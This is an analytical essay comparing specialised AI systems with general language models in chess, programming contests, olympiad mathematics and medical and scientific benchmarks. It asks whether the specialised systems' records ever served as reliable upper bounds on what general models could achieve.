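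On Lichess the network was rated 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest the gap may exist because people resign lost games while programs play on, because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

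The rating against programs is more useful here because Ruoss and colleagues have comparable figures for other systems. Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, the version that labelled the training data, was rated 2713. The network's expected score against it is about 8%. Smaller networks had lower ratings, 2054 at 9 million parameters and 2156 at 136 million, but Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether an even larger network would match Stockfish.

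Memorising positions cannot explain the results, because the largest network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training. However, when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, the program had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them, because the network tended to switch between different ways of winning.

For a model that must answer at once, a searchless network is a closer reference point than a full engine, though it is not a fixed one either. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level with a single pass per position and no search. *CHSM8* (2026) reports 1,000-game matches in which several searchless networks, including DeepMind's, played against Stockfish set to a rating of 2000. The strongest group of networks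 rated between 2230 and 2580.

### How well general models play

The best general model of 2023 at chess was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a given text. Ruoss and colleagues gave it the record of the game so far and had it write the next move, and it earned a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. They left out GPT-4 because Carlini had found that the model struggled to finish a game without an illegal move.

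Later chat models often played worse. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves but got no record of earlier moves. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, won 45.4% of their games on average. The other models won 0.7%, and 71.9% of their games ended in a loss because they failed to follow the instructions. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, also played an adjustable engine and earned a rating of 758 on a scale meant to match Chess.com's ratings.

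Small changes to the test had large effects. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, OpenAI's o4-mini improved its score against the random player from 73.3% to 96.7%.

*ChessArena* (2025) counts illegal moves separately from answers in the wrong format. When o3 had no list of legal moves, 1.6% of its answers were illegal moves and 51.1% were in the wrong format. In the benchmark's blindfold mode, these rates were 2.1% and 7.4%. Providing a list of legal moves cut the rate of illegal moves from 8.7% to 0.3% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, and from 30.7% to 0.2% for a small model trained for chess.

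A model that makes an illegal move 2.1% of the time, independently on each turn, has a 57% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. The result of the game then depends on whether the rules allow another try.

In August 2025, Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a chess exhibition for language models. Chessdom reported that the models played through text input without tools and that o3 won. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the platform's technical report, covers leading models as of February 2026. Each pair of models played 40 games. The models received the position and the record of moves but no list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it made four invalid attempts on one turn.

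Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325 points, ahead of o3 with 1009, GPT-5.2 with 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 236. The scale sets the weakest model to zero, so these numbers cannot be read as human ratings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 316-point lead over o3 gives it an expected score of 86% against that model. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* also describes a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models. But progress was uneven, since GPT-5.2 ranked below the older o3.

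*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports the newest ratings. With high reasoning effort, Gemini-3.1-Pro rated 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 on a scale tied to Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730 and the median FIDE Master, two titles lower, has 2470. The eight opponents included four versions of Stockfish limited to between 10 and 3,000 positions per move (Novaknown, *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo*, 2026). Each model played only 32 games, so the 130-point difference between Gemini and GPT could be due to chance.

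The four ratings below are from different scales and tests, so their order is not a ranking.

| Model | Rating | Scale | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1755 | Lichess, against programs | Record of the game |
| o3 (low) | 758 | Estimate for Chess.com | Board and legal moves on request, no record |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | Weakest model set to 0 | Position and record, three retries |
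| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | Tied to Lichess through Leela | High reasoning effort, 32 games |

Puzzles test chess skill without relying on a rating scale. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, published in December 2025, has 100 new positions, each with one best move. The best model at the time solved under 40%. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the two best, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%. Stockfish supplied the answers, so it would score 100% by definition. Its score is therefore useless as a forecast on this benchmark, because no model can score above 100%.

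### The gap since 2023

In 2023, chess engines were much stronger than general models. Given 1.5 seconds per position, Stockfish had a rating of 2940 against programs on Lichess, 1,185 points above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. With that difference in rating, the language model should score about one point in 900 games against Stockfish. It was also rated 544 points below DeepMind's searchless network.

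Bhaskar and colleagues rated one of Leela's networks, playing without search, at 2987. That is 786 points above Gemini-3.1-Pro, which should score about 1% against the network. This lead in 2026 is larger than the lead DeepMind's network had over the best general model of 2023. Bhaskar and colleagues did not rate a full-strength Stockfish.

The 446-point difference between the general models' ratings of 1755 and 2201 could come from the choice of Lichess scale rather than from better play, since DeepMind's network rated nearly 600 points higher against people than against programs. The newer ratings may also be too high. Bhaskar and colleagues rated Queen, their language model joined to the Leela network, at 2697, whereas the test in *CHSM8* put it at 2354.

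General models have improved since they struggled to finish games, but so have specialised networks, and these figures give no sign that general models are about to overtake them. Even with direct access to the specialised network's internal signals, Queen played 290 points below the network alone.

### Playing better than the training games

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. A model that learns to imitate players rated below 1500 could therefore play above 1500, so the players' ratings don't give a reliable, tighter upper bound than the engine's rating.

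The proposed explanation is low-temperature sampling. A language model gives each possible move a probability, and the temperature T controls how strongly it favours the most likely moves. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the model imitates the mix of moves in its data, and as T falls it plays the most common move more often.

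In a hypothetical position, 40% of weak players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among six bad ones. A model that imitates these players perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.25, because 0.4⁴ is much larger than six times 0.1⁴. Lowering the temperature largely cancels out the players' different mistakes, as a majority vote would.

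This does not work when most players make the same mistake, because a low temperature then makes the mistake more frequent. So even a model that only imitates can play better than the best player in its training data, but the result does not mean that it can reach any level by training on weak games.

### One pass, written reasoning and search

The best searchless network is the natural reference for a general model that has to name a move at once. General models that answer this way play far worse. In tests by Kolasani and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before answering, blundered on 31.3% of its moves, meaning that each of those moves lowered its chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. But the reference is not a strict limit, because general models can have far more parameters than the 270 million of DeepMind's network, whose results improved with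 size.

A language model that reasons in writing runs another pass for each token, so it can list candidate moves, work out the replies and change its first choice. With medium reasoning effort, o4-mini blundered on 4.2% of its moves. Because of the extra passes, a one-pass rating is not an upper bound for models that reason in writing, even though the best of them still play worse than the best one-pass networks.

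Such a model could carry out an engine's search in writing, but very slowly. Epoch AI allows a million tokens per puzzle. If a model needed 50 tokens per position, which is a guess, it could cover 20,000 positions. When Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to check moves for Queen's training data, Stockfish examined between 100,000 and 1 million positions per check, according to Novaknown. This difference in efficiency is a good reason to expect Stockfish to stay ahead of written reasoning for some time, but it isn't proof, because a model with better judgement needs to examine fewer positions.

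If a programmer puts a search program around a general model, or lets the model call the chess engine Stockfish, the ratings for unaided play no longer apply. With Stockfish, the model can copy the engine's moves.

For unaided play, the engine's rating has been a safe upper bound so far, but it would have been equally correct if general models had made no progress since 2023 or had reached grandmaster level, so a forecaster can't use it to predict how much they will improve. The most likely way for general models to get much closer is for a developer to train one on billions of positions labelled by an engine. Epoch AI considers the broader significance of chess low, so developers may not bother. Ruoss and colleagues also think that a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than the engine that labelled its data. All its labels come from one engine, so it can't benefit from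 different players' mistakes cancelling out.

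## Programming contests and olympiad mathematics: specialised systems overtaken

General models have overtaken the specialised systems that once held the records in programming contests and olympiad mathematics, though they are still far behind chess engines at chess. A forecaster who took one of those records as an upper bound would usually have been wrong within about a year.

Such a bound was open to doubt from the start. In both fields the answer follows from the question, so M, the highest score any system could reach, is 100%. The specialised systems scored well below that, and the best human contestants had already scored higher than the systems. The bound therefore depended entirely on the premise of equal resources.

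### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

In a typical programming contest, competitors have about three hours to solve between five and ten problems. Each problem comes with a long description and a few example inputs and outputs. A server runs each submitted program on hidden tests, and the program must be correct and fast enough to pass. Codeforces, a website that holds weekly contests, rates competitors with a system much like Elo.

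*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a system that DeepMind built for these contests. DeepMind trained a transformer on 715 gigabytes of public code, then fine-tuned it on past contest problems and their solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs and discarded those that failed the examples in the problem description. It then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on further test inputs, to avoid submitting several that behaved alike, and submitted at most ten.

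Generating so many programs helps because even a model that is rarely right can produce a correct program given enough attempts. If each program is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k programs is correct is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is one in 100,000, a single attempt almost always fails, but a million attempts almost always include a correct program. The system then has to find a correct program with only ten submissions.

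In simulations of ten contests, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average, and Li and colleagues estimated its rating at 1238.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes the next version, which used fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro, a general model. Running the candidate programs on each problem's example tests removed about 95% of them, leaving around 50,000 per problem. AlphaCode 2 grouped these by behaviour and kept the ten largest groups, and a second fine-tuned Gemini model picked the most promising program from each. The system solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, and did better than an estimated 85% of participants.

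Progress in general models was already raising the specialised system's score. The report described the switch to Gemini as key to AlphaCode 2's improvement, and AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's performance with a million. Its score of 43% might still have looked like a reasonable upper bound, because the report also noted that generally available AI systems performed poorly at these contests.

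### o1, o1-ioi and o3

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a general reasoning model. With ten submissions per problem, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had a Codeforces rating of 808. An early version of o1, o1-preview, reached 1258, and o1 reached 1673. By the Elo formula, o1-preview's 20-point lead over AlphaCode gives it an expected score of 53%, so the two were about equal, while o1's 435-point lead over AlphaCode gives it an expected score of 92%.

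Whether o1 beat AlphaCode 2 is less clear. OpenAI put o1 at the 89th percentile of rated competitors, whereas AlphaCode 2's 85% referred to the people who entered particular contests. The choice of comparison group makes a large difference. The original AlphaCode beat fewer than half of the entrants in its contests, yet its rating was higher than that of 72% of recently active users.

OpenAI also built a specialised version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how this system, o1-ioi, worked. The developers first continued o1's training on hard programming problems. They then designed a strategy for the contest, where each problem has several subtasks that earn points separately:

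- The system generated 10,000 programs for each subtask.
- The model wrote 256 random test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
- The system ranked the groups using a learned estimate of quality and the number of tests their programs failed.
- It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest.

On Codeforces, the extra training raised the rating from o1's 1673 to 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. Three-quarters of the gain over o1 came from the strategy developers built around the model.

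At the olympiad, o1-ioi worked under the same rules as the students, with ten hours for six problems, and scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 submissions allowed per problem at random would have earned 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, so it was generating many good programs that its strategy failed to select.

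OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, used no hand-designed contest strategy. The developers gave it whole problems, generated 1,024 answers for each one, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computing. It scored 395.64 on the same olympiad, beating o1-ioi even when o1-ioi had 200 times as many submissions. Its Codeforces rating was 2724, which was 510 points above o1-ioi's and corresponds to an expected score of 95% against it.

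One weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI tested o3 on the olympiad after the event, with a version trained on more recent data. The company reports that the training data ended before the contest and that a search of it found none of the problems. Live contests have since supported the result. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

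OpenAI's model came second in the division for open-ended optimisation problems at the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Japan. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were not good enough in 2025 to enter the division for exact algorithms. In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions, solving all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

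### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Students have to write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the two specialised systems that the company combined for the 2024 contest. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. For training, the developers fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements, and whenever it found one that passed the check, its language model trained on it. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Its language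 model proposed constructions, and its symbolic engine worked out their consequences.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They worked under easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, though they solved one within minutes. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

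A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's general model, read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it solved five problems within the students' time limit and scored 35 points. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models.

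The seven-point gain slightly overstates the progress because the two exams were different. The gold threshold was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so relative to the students, AI went from one point below the threshold to exactly meeting it. The larger change was that the general model did not need a translator or extra days.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) also reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models, which all scored 42. These results differ in who graded them.

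| Year | System | Score | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians, using the IMO's rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 | Company claim |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
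| 2026 | Four models tested by Das | 42 | AI agents based on Claude |

The last entry is the weakest evidence. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), which reports how Das graded the answers, points out that much of the press treated all six perfect scores as equivalent. Official grading also has limits because it covers only the written solutions. In 2025, the IMO did not check Google's system or how it produced its answers. For the 2026 entries, Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that the two companies had not published enough detail to compare the models' size, compute or number of attempts, so it is not known how far either system was built for mathematics.

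### How training replaced the hand-built parts

General models caught up largely through the kind of training that DeepSeek used for r1, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

OpenAI has not published the details for o1 or o3, but *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this training used at the chip company NVIDIA. In each step, NVIDIA's smaller model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the program got full credit and 0 otherwise. The method compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns from a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail.

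If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is about 15% when p is 1%, and 97% when p is 20%. A model that can already solve some of the hard problems therefore gets far more out of the same training. This may partly explain why these methods began to work so well once the underlying general models were strong.

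Long written reasoning lets a model do work that AlphaCode's developers had assigned to separate programs. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared its outputs with those of its faster solution. This served much the same purpose as o1-ioi's test inputs and groups. According to OpenAI, o3 learned the technique during training, without anyone designing it for the model.

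The explanation is less complete in mathematics. AlphaProof had also learned from checkable answers, so reinforcement learning alone does not account for the difference. Google DeepMind explained in 2024 that a computer can verify formal proofs but people have written few of them, while ordinary mathematical writing is far more plentiful but does not stop a model from making plausible mistakes. By 2025, Gemini could work reliably enough in ordinary language to use this larger supply. Luong and Lockhart credit new reinforcement learning methods and the ability to explore several solutions in parallel, but they do not explain how proofs were judged correct during training.

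Hand-built strategies can still raise a model's score. Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned a large NVIDIA model for contests and had it submit ten programs per round, using the scores from each round to write the next ten. On the 2025 IOI problems, the average score rose from 344 points after one round to 502 after five. A version prepared for the 2026 contest scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best student. NVIDIA ran that test itself, under the students' time and submission limits but without supervision from the organisers.

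### Are the general models partly specialised?

One objection is that these general models were not very general, so one specialised system had simply replaced another. Their developers knew that contests were a prominent test and trained for them. Luong and Lockhart say they gave their version of Gemini additional training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a collection of high-quality solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. For the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), Google DeepMind (2025) describes training Gemini on some of the hardest programming problems available and having several copies test and improve one another's solutions.

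The objection is strong for the 2025 olympiad result and weaker for programming. OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for each contest, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5, a model sold for general use, solved eleven of the twelve ICPC problems. Training on checkable problems also improved performance in many other areas. The first o1 model beat GPT-4o in 54 of 57 subjects on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, although people did not prefer o1-preview's answers on some writing tasks.

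Evidence from research mathematics is mixed. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. Asharq Al-Awsat cites another study in which every model scored below 10% on 25 unpublished research problems. The first result would be surprising if the models had learned only contest tricks, but the second suggests that a perfect olympiad score is a poor guide to ability in some kinds of research.

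The forecast fails even if the objection is right, because a model with added contest training still counts as general. Excluding every such model from the definition would leave a bound that applies to hardly any model people use, since the leading developers now routinely train on checkable problems.

A system can be specialised in its purpose, its training, its instructions or the machinery around it. AlphaCode had a narrow purpose, narrow fine-tuning data and machinery built for contests. OpenAI's o3 had a broad purpose and no contest machinery, but a great deal of training on code. The olympiad version of Gemini Deep Think had a broad purpose, with mathematical training and instructions added. A forecaster needs to specify in advance which kinds of specialisation a model may have, and whether it may run programs or make thousands of attempts.

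With that distinction, the results support the equal-resources premise fairly well. o1-ioi scored higher than o1, the model it was specialised from, and both NVIDIA models also improved after specialisation. With a single attempt at the 2025 IOI problems, the larger one rose from 45.5% to 50.7% and the smaller one from 21.7% to 48.5%.

Forecasting from that comparison failed. With a single attempt, GLM 5.2, a newer general model from another developer, scored 66% on the same problems, well above either specialised NVIDIA model. A better starting model raised scores more than specialisation did. NVIDIA had also trained its specialised models on solutions written by a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When specialised systems are built from general ones, their scores rise as general models improve, so those scores cannot serve as a fixed upper bound on general models.

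### How long each record stood

*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) dates AlphaCode's introduction to February 2022. Each interval in the table runs from the publication of a specialised system's result to the publication of a higher score by a general model.

| Specialised record | Published | General model that passed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, rating 1238 | February 2022 | o1-preview and o1, September 2024 | 31 months |
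| AlphaCode 2, 85th percentile | December 2023 | o1, September 2024, or o3, February 2025 | 9 or 14 months |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 points | July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | 12 months |
| o1-ioi, 213 points | September 2024 | o3, February 2025 | 5 months |

AlphaCode's record lasted much longer than the others, so using it as an upper bound would have given a correct one-year forecast but a wrong three-year forecast. AlphaCode 2 has a range because it is unclear whether o1 beat it. In mathematics, the time depends on whether Gemini counts as a general model despite its extra training and hints. If it does not, the next candidates in these results are the models that Das tested in July 2026, which would double the time to 24 months.

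The olympiad figure also partly reflects the contest's yearly schedule, because a general model could have become good enough months before there was a new exam to test it on. In the announcement that presented AlphaProof, Google DeepMind said it had already tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems and called the results promising.

The four intervals are also not independent, because OpenAI's o-series models beat all three programming records and Gemini Deep Think relied on similar training. The intervals got shorter mainly because the later specialised systems appeared just before this training spread. The intervals are therefore weak evidence about how long a specialised record will last in a field where nobody can check answers automatically.

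## Medical questions: general models against models tuned for medicine

In November 2023 a general model beat the best medically tuned model on exam questions without further training. But when two models share a base, the tuned one often does better on the task its developers tuned it for. Both results are possible because most medical models are general models with extra training, so a medical model's score depends on which general model its developers started from.

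### How developers make a medical model

Developers trained early medical language models, such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, on biomedical text from the start. These models were small, and at that size focusing on medical text gave a clear advantage. As general models grew, developers began to adapt them instead. Google made Med-PaLM by tuning Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, on examples that five clinicians prepared. For Med-PaLM 2, it fine-tuned its newer general model, PaLM 2, partly on data from the benchmarks discussed below.

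The score of a medical model made by tuning a general model depends on the general models available at the time. If the base model scores B on a medical test and tuning adds g, the medical model scores B + g. A later general model that scores B′ without medical tuning will beat it if B′ − B is larger than g. *Specialist or Generalist?* cites research suggesting that language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text, so a better base can bring a large gain. The medical model keeps its old base until someone repeats the tuning on a new one.

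On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. Med-PaLM 2 had both a better base model and different tuning, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the 18.9-point difference.

### How Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. With five fixed example questions in its prompt, it scored 81.4% on MedQA, 5.1 points below Med-PaLM 2. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether better prompting could close this gap. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, and one member worked at OpenAI. Their method, Medprompt, leaves GPT-4's parameters unchanged:

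1. GPT-4 answers every question in a dataset's training set and writes out its reasoning. The system discards the questions it gets wrong and stores the rest.
2. For each test question, the system finds the five stored questions closest to it in meaning, and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's own reasoning and answers.
3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time. This counteracts its tendency to favour certain positions in the list.
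4. The system submits the most common answer.

None of these steps is specific to medicine. Compared with asking the bare question, Medprompt added 7.1 points on average on the medical datasets and 7.3 points on eight other exams, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing.

The medical tests were nine multiple-choice datasets. MedQA has 1,273 questions, and MedMCQA has 4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA has 500 research questions, which the model answers yes, no or maybe after reading text from a paper's abstract. The other six are medical and biological subjects from MMLU.

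| Dataset | GPT-4, five examples | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Medprompt's lead over Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.4 | 86.5 | 90.2 | 3.7 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 0.2 |
| MedMCQA | 72.4 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 6.8 |
| Clinical knowledge | 86.4 | 88.7 | 95.8 | 7.1 |
| Medical genetics | 92.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 6.0 |
| Anatomy | 80.0 | 84.4 | 89.6 | 5.2 |
| Professional medicine | 93.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
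| College biology | 95.1 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 2.1 |
| College medicine | 76.9 | 83.2 | 89.0 | 5.8 |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 scored below Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine datasets. With Medprompt, it led on eight and tied on one, and its average lead was 4.1 points. On MedQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 13.5% to 9.8%, a reduction of 27%. The lead on PubMedQA was a single question. PubMedQA's abstracts may not always contain enough information to answer their questions, so the best achievable score could be lower there, but Nori and colleagues did not estimate it.

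Written reasoning improved the MedQA score most, by 3.4 points, while adding examples and shuffling the answer options improved it by 2.2 points each. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. With everything else the same, GPT-4 scored 86.9% using explanations it had written itself and 83.8% using those that experts had written for Med-PaLM 2.

Some details of the comparison favoured Med-PaLM 2. Google had reported its best result on each dataset from several prompting methods, whereas Nori and colleagues used one method throughout. Med-PaLM 2 also needed up to 44 model runs per question, compared with five for Medprompt. Nori and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset until the end to check that they had not fitted the prompt to particular questions. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the others.

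Medprompt used the datasets' training questions and correct answers as examples in prompts rather than for tuning, so its result does not show that a general model can do without medical data. GPT-4 may also have seen some test questions during its original training. An earlier check by members of the team found no sign of memorisation, and GPT-4 did similarly well on exam questions behind a paywall, but neither check could rule it out. Nori and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice exams do not measure how useful a model would be in medical practice.

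The largest confound is the base model. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came from different companies, neither of which has published its model's size, and GPT-4 may have been the better base. Nori and colleagues did not test a version of GPT-4 tuned for medicine, so their result does not show whether tuning would have beaten prompting on the same model. They regarded fine-tuning as a possible complement to prompting.

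A forecaster who took Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% as an upper bound would have relied on the equal-resources premise, since nothing suggested that this score was close to the limit. GPT-4 was already available, and its score rose from 81.4% with a simple prompt to 90.2% when only the elicitation changed. The simple prompt had therefore made the specialised model's lead look safe when it was not.

Both base models are now several generations old, but more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In a study of medical images, Zhong and colleagues cite work by Vishwanath and colleagues, who compared leading general models with specialised clinical AI tools on medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians and real clinical queries. The general models did better on all three.

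### Comparisons at equal size

*Specialist or Generalist?* gets closer to testing the equal-resources premise because all the models in its main comparison started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, LLaMA-7B. The researchers trained one copy as a generalist on 52,000 varied instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and trained a separate copy for each specialist on 10,000 examples of its target task.

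The specialists scored higher in every comparison. At judging whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative, the specialist scored 98.11% and the generalist 91.68%. On SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks, the specialist scored 54.92 and the generalist 25.54. On tests of particular skills, the specialists scored 77% against 35% for understanding and 63% against 28% for reasoning.

Training data, rather than model size, can explain these gaps, because only the specialists had been trained on the tasks in the test. The SuperNI results were scored with Rouge-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so learning the expected format would raise the score by itself. The SuperNI "specialist" was also hardly narrow, since its training examples came from 756 datasets. None of these tasks was specifically medical, but the results show how much task-specific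 training can improve a small model's performance.

The advantage did not carry over well to related tasks. The researchers trained specialists on 223 classification datasets and tested them on 29 others, with accuracy between 51% and 58%. Training the specialists on the general instructions beforehand raised their accuracy by about 6 points on average.

Medical tuning can make a model slightly worse. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In one test, the models read a hospital note and chose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the other test, the models decided whether a term in a note was jargon that a layperson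 probably wouldn't understand. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

UltraMedical labelled terms as jargon too readily. Of the 368 items it got wrong and the general model got right, 367 involved labelling an ordinary term, such as "tablet", as jargon. Keng and Sun then adjusted how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, which raised UltraMedical's score on this test to 56.1%. They conclude that the tuning had mostly put too much weight on certain parts of the network, without reorganising the model's knowledge.

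The two models have the same size and architecture, but Keng and Sun could not control UltraMedical's tuning data or procedure. They also tested only one pair, and a different medical model might have done better. UltraMedical's developers tuned it for medicine in general, not for these two tests, whereas the equal-resources premise concerns a system built for the specific task. The study is therefore better evidence against assuming that a "medical" model will be good at every medical task than against the premise.

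*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study of 18 models that handle both images and text. It compares general models with medical models from the same family, such as Google's Gemma 3 with MedGemma. The 12 datasets include X-rays, tissue samples, skin images and eye scans.

Used as released, the medical models were about 7 percentage points better than the general models at answering questions about images (95% interval: 1 to 12 points). They were also about 4 points better at diagnosis, but that lead could be due to chance. Diagnosis was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

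Zhong and colleagues then lightly trained the general models on the target datasets. These models now beat the medical models by 9 points on questions and 18 points at diagnosis. The comparison is unequal because the medical models received no such training, and one of the datasets, CheXpert, provides over 223,000 training images. Still, lightly training a general model may be the practical choice for a hospital with its own labelled images.

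Another comparison gave both kinds of model the extra training, using types of image that were rare or absent in the medical models' earlier training. The general models scored 6 points higher on questions and 5 points higher on diagnosis, though the diagnosis lead was not statistically significant. The fairest test of the equal-resources premise would give both models extra training on the types of image that the medical model specialises in, but the main comparisons do not include this test.

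The question-answering models in each pair had similar numbers of parameters, between 4 and 8 billion. The diagnosis models were less closely matched in size. The medical model MedSigLIP is over four times as large as the general SigLIP. In the other family, the general model BLIP-2 has 1.17 billion parameters, while the medical models have between 137 and 196 million. BLIP-2 produced one of the most striking results, scoring 86.7% on a set of eye images where the best medical model scored 81.3% after the same kind of training.

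### Scientific reasoning across unequal models

General models lead by a wider margin when the models compared are not matched for size. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental results, such as spectra, microscope images and measurement tables, from chemistry, biology and materials science. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%.

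The best specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%, and the best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. Using the best specialised score as an upper bound on general models would have given a bound almost 26 points too low. Intern-S2 Preview-397B still beat several mid-ranking general models.

Han and colleagues suggest that training on scientific material teaches terms and facts, while these questions also require a model to read experimental images and reason from them. Their error analysis supports this explanation. Imprecise image reading was the most common cause of mistakes, accounting for a median of 33.4% of errors across the models, so a science-tuned model with mediocre vision would do badly on these questions however much chemistry it knew.

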